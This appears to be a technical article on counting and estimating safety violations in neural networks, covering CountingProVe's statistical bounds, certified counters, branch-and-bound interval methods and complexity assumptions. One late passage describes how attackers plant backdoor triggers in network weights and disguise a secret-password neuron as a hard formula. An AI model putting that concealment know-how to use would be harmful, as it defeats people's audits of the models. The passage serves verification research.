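Yang and colleagues also wanted results that users can check. Their counter writes a certificate that lists the violations left after the last parity condition, with a proof that there are no others. A separate, formally verified program checks the proof. This pipeline completed and certified 827 of the 960 counts (86%). The best earlier pipeline completed 663 counts but certified only 41 (4%), because its certificates had to list the values of a huge number of auxiliary variables and most were too large to check in time. A certificate shows only that the program carried out its steps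 correctly for the random choices it made, so there is still a 20% chance that those choices led to a bad estimate.

Certificates have already proved useful. While developing the pipeline, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver that conventional testing would probably have missed. They also note that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers.

### Exact counting by splitting the inputs

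For general networks, Marzari and colleagues count exactly by calling a verifier many times. They use it to check whether a box of inputs contains any violation and whether it contains any safe input. If it contains both, they cut the box in half and repeat the checks on each half. Otherwise the whole box is either safe or violating, and they add its size to the total.

In a 2023 test on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the count took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours for five inputs.

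Most of the method's running time goes to the region near the boundary between safe and violating inputs. On a grid with k values for each of d input variables, a typical boundary passes through about k^(d−1) cells. With 1,000 values per variable, the boundary passes through about 1,000 cells for two variables and 10¹² for five.

For two inputs, there is a much faster way. A grid with three decimal digits has 1,001², or about a million, points. These networks have about 1,100 weights, so running one on every point takes roughly a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. (Marzari and colleagues seem to have used the same grid size for ACAS Xu. The 23,547 violations they report for a rate of 2.35% are 2.35% of 1,001², but these networks have five inputs, so the actual number should be far larger.)

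### How CountingProVe gets a correct lower bound

Because exact counting was too slow, Marzari and colleagues designed a randomized estimator, CountingProVe. It looks for violations by random sampling, cuts the input box at the median of those it finds, and tosses a coin to decide which part to keep. After s cuts, it counts the violations in the remaining box exactly. Each run then computes

$$R = 2^{\,s-\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{violations in the remaining box}}{\text{all allowed inputs}},$$

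where β is a small positive number. The program does t independent runs and reports the smallest R as a lower bound on the violation rate.

Wherever the program cuts, a given violation is in exactly one of the two parts, and the coin flip keeps that part with probability 1/2, so the violation remains after all s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ. Multiplying by 2ˢ corrects for this, so the average of R is exactly 2^(−β) times the true rate.

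Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. R can therefore exceed the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported bound is too high only if all t runs are too high, so

$$\Pr[\text{the lower bound is wrong}] \le 2^{-\beta t}.$$

Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives a probability of at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%, that their lower bound on the violation rate is wrong. To get an upper bound, they apply the same method to safe inputs and subtract the result from 100%. They state the same confidence for the whole interval as for one bound, but either bound can be wrong, so the proof guarantees only 98.4% confidence that both are right.

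The proof doesn't limit how far the lower bound can fall below the true rate. Suppose a network has 2⁴⁵ possible inputs and one violation, and the program makes 45 cuts that each halve the box, leaving one input. With probability 2⁻⁴⁵, that input is the violation and R is about 99%. Otherwise R is 0. R is correct on average, but no single run gives a good estimate of the true rate. The smallest of 350 results will almost certainly be 0, which is a correct but useless lower bound.

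CountingProVe doesn't contradict the theorem that no efficient program can estimate the number of violations within a fixed factor unless NP = RP, because its lower bound can be 0 even when violations exist. A program that always prints 0 also gives a correct lower bound. A lower bound guaranteed to be positive whenever violations exist would already answer the verification question, which is whether there are any violations. CountingProVe returns a positive bound only if all 350 final boxes contain a violation.

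### The price of the tolerance β

The factor 2^(−β) also limits how narrow the interval can be. Suppose every cut divides the violations, or the safe inputs, exactly in half. With a true violation rate v, the program then returns

$$\text{lower bound} = 2^{-\beta}v, \qquad \text{upper bound} = 1-2^{-\beta}(1-v).$$

The interval has a width of 1 − 2^(−β), whatever the true rate is. For β = 0.02, that is 1.4 percentage points.

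Marzari and colleagues tried three values of β on a network with two inputs and a true violation rate of 55.22%. They increased t for smaller β to keep the confidence at about 99%. The last column gives how many runs of the network on random inputs would guarantee an interval of the reported width at 99% confidence.

| β | Runs (t) | Width due to β alone | Reported width | Reported time | Random runs for the same width |
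|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 points | 64.96 points | 32 seconds | 26 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 points | 7.81 points | 8 minutes | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 points | 3.37 points | 34 minutes | 9,300 |

The effect is clearest for networks without violations. Marzari and colleagues report that all 45 networks satisfy ACAS Xu property 3, which concerns an aircraft directly ahead and approaching. For the five networks in their table, CountingProVe took about three and a half hours per network and returned intervals that start at 0% and end between 2.26% and 2.88%.

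These numbers result almost entirely from the settings. All inputs are safe, so an ideal run would estimate the safe rate at 2^(−0.02), or 98.6%. The upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1.4% on average, before the program picks the least favourable of its 350 runs.

Most of the remaining width comes from the cuts. The program samples three million points to find each median, so each cut misses the true middle slightly. Over 45 cuts, this produces a typical error of about 0.4% in the result. The lowest of 350 results is usually about three times this error below the average, which adds 1.1 percentage points. The predicted upper bound is therefore 2.5%, and the five reported bounds average 2.48%. These intervals reflect the program's settings and contain almost no information about the networks.

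CountingProVe's samples can give a tighter bound than the interval it returns. If the three million points sampled before the first cut include no violation, the violation rate is below about 1.5 in a million with 99% confidence. For network 3_3 and property 2, CountingProVe returned an interval from 0% to 2.54% after 245 minutes, while the complete verifier proved in 74 seconds that there are no violations.

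A smaller β narrows the intervals but requires a proportionally larger t. An upper bound of one in a million would require a β of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, about five million runs of the program instead of 350, and much more accurate cuts.

### Does CountingProVe run in polynomial time?

Marzari and colleagues state that their estimator runs in polynomial time if the number of samples and the time limit for each exact count are polynomial in the instance size N, and if each cut shrinks the instance by at least a fixed fraction. They conclude that about log N cuts leave an instance of constant size, which even an exponential-time verifier can solve quickly.

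In complexity theory, however, the size of an instance is the length of its description. Halving the set of inputs removes only one bit from each input and leaves the network unchanged. For a network with 100 input bits, log₂ 100, or about seven, halvings leave 93 bits, which is about 10²⁸ inputs. If N instead stands for the number of possible inputs, log₂ N halvings are enough to reach a single input, but trying every input then also takes time polynomial in N.

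The second condition can fail too. If all violations lie near one end of an input's range, their median is also near that end, and the larger part may contain 99% of the box.

Making more cuts is a simple solution to both problems. The coin picks the smaller part half of the time, and this part contains at most half of the inputs. For a network with n input bits, about 2n cuts therefore usually leave only a handful of inputs, and the program can run the network on each of them. With polynomially many samples per cut, the total time is polynomial. The claim about speed is therefore essentially right, but the result is still only a lower bound and may be far too low.

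### Intervals that hold with certainty

For some uses, 99% confidence isn't enough. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute intervals that are certain to contain the true probability of a safe output. Like the exact counter of Marzari and colleagues, their algorithm cuts the input space into boxes. For each box, it calculates a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's outputs, instead of calling a complete verifier. This is much faster, but the range may be too wide to show whether the box is safe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output. One minus the total probability of the violating boxes is an upper bound, and the difference between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

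We can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a valid interval. It can stop early if we only need to know whether a probability exceeds some limit. For example, Boetius and colleagues check whether a network approves disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others. If the true ratio is exactly 80%, the algorithm may never stop, so their proof that it finds the answer excludes this case.

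On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, the algorithm solved a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from income data, with one to eight inputs and up to 10,000 neurons, and solved seven of its eight problems within an hour each. They acknowledge that the results aren't completely certain, because the program doesn't account for rounding errors in its arithmetic.

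Li and colleagues place the cuts more carefully. They sample inputs, keep mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fit a decision tree that separates the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. The tree's leaves are the new boxes, so large safe regions stay in one piece. The table gives their results for normally distributed inputs on a modern graphics processor.

| Networks | Inputs | Width of the interval | Time |
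|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 1.5 to 7.6 points | 47 to 386 seconds |
| Rocket-landing controller, four tests | 9 | 7.9 to 65 points | 13 to 34 seconds |

An earlier tool, ProbStar, produced wider intervals in all these tests. Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. But their version always halves the longest side of a box, while Boetius and colleagues get better results by choosing the cut that should tighten the output range most. The timeouts therefore don't show how the original program would have performed.

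A guaranteed interval takes more computation than one that holds with high confidence. Running the network on about 65,000 random inputs would give a 99.9% confidence interval 1.5 points wide, as narrow as the best one in the table. For a network with 300 hidden neurons, that takes less than a second.

The computation required also rises steeply with precision. If we cut each of d inputs into k slices, about k^(d−1) of the kᵈ boxes lie on the boundary, so the undecided share is about 1/k. Halving the width of the interval requires doubling k, which multiplies the number of boundary boxes by 2^(d−1), or 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine. Narrowing an interval with five inputs from 1.5 points to one in a million would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ times as many boxes. If the violations fill only a small corner of the space, the boundary is smaller and fewer boxes are needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge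 that the computation their method requires still grows this way in the worst case.

Dividing up the input space is impractical for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the neurons instead. They consider separately the cases where a ReLU neuron is active and where it is inactive, because the neuron is linear in each. They report that this works better than earlier methods for networks with many inputs, including image classifiers. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron. For each case, the method must also compute the probability that a random input satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Wang and Tsiotras describe this as easy for normally distributed inputs, which is true for a single inequality. For several inequalities, there is generally no simple formula, so programs have to integrate numerically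 or sample, which can bring back some of the uncertainty.

Other recent methods are probabilistic by design. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses random samples to estimate narrower ranges for each neuron's values, then uses these ranges in an ordinary verification method. It gives answers for some competition problems on which formal verifiers are inconclusive. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses a few simple shapes to describe the input regions that produce a given output, and gives statistical guarantees for how pure the shapes are and how much of those regions they cover.

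Both papers rely on tolerance limits, a statistical method from the 1940s. After 6,900 random runs, for example, we can be 99.9% confident that at most one input in a thousand gives an output above the largest one seen. Such limits give upper bounds on the violation rate, which are much weaker than a proof that no violation exists.

### Do the hard cases occur in trained networks?

The hardness proofs use artificial networks with logical formulas built into their weights, and one can object that training is unlikely to produce anything similar. The results for binarized networks partly support this objection. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for these networks, but the solver of Yang and colleagues needed only a second on average. Most of the estimates also finished in time.

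These networks were small, and small instances of NP-complete problems are often easy. Even so, 92 of the 960 estimates didn't finish within 5,000 seconds. No known property of trained networks both makes counting easy and can be checked efficiently. Without one, a guarantee that a tool will always estimate the count within 10% in polynomial time must also hold for artificially constructed networks. The theorem shows that this is impossible unless NP = RP.

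The theorem doesn't rule out success on a particular network, so a counter can try, and report a failure if it runs out of time. If it finishes, its guarantee is as good as it would be for an easy problem. But we can't know in advance how much computation a guarantee for a given network will take, or whether we will get one.

Trained networks can also have violations that sampling misses. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of networks to jump over obstacles in a simple grid world or to steer a robot without a map. They used a formal tool to find the regions where small changes to the input cause bad decisions. In some cases the vulnerable inputs were concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would be unlikely to find. Even a few such inputs could make the system much less safe. A robot doesn't encounter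 inputs uniformly at random, so a small region can matter a great deal if the robot's route leads through it.

The unsafe regions also moved unpredictably during training. A count for one version of a network may therefore be of little use for the next, and the network's owner may have to repeat the full count after each round of training.

The worst case matters most when somebody makes a network unsafe on purpose. Baluta and colleagues studied networks that an attacker had trained to give a chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern. They found that the attack's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its success rate on all inputs with the pattern. An attacker who can set the weights directly can add a neuron that fires only on a secret password, and we would never find that password just by running the network. We could find it by inspecting the weights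 if it were plainly visible there, but an attacker can disguise it as the solution to a formula that is hard to solve.

### Which assumptions do the limits depend on?

Most of the limits on counting and estimating depend on unproved assumptions. In October 2026, new algorithms refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The table shows which results this affects.

| Limit for general ReLU networks | Assumption | Effect of the 2026 algorithms |
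|---|---|---|
| No exact count in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | none |
| No FPRAS for the number of violations | NP ≠ RP | none |
| Exact counting is on no fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy | the hierarchy doesn't collapse | none |
| No efficient estimates for rates slightly below 1/Nᶜ, where N is the number of inputs | Satisfiability Hypothesis, for randomized algorithms | this hypothesis replaces the refuted one |
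| No estimate of the average output at a better rate than random sampling | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | only the version for clauses of unlimited length is still open |
| About 1/p runs needed to find violations with a rate of p, if we can only run the network | none | none |

The new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time, so they don't show that P = NP or that NP = RP. P ≠ NP is a safer assumption than NP ≠ RP, because RP contains P and so NP ≠ RP implies P ≠ NP. Many complexity theorists believe that randomness never makes the difference between polynomial and longer running times, in which case the two assumptions are equivalent.

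The algorithms don't make exact counting practical for networks either. With one variable for every logic gate, a network with 100 input bits might become a formula with a million variables. For a formula of that size, the proven bound on the algorithms' running time is much worse than the time it takes to try all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.
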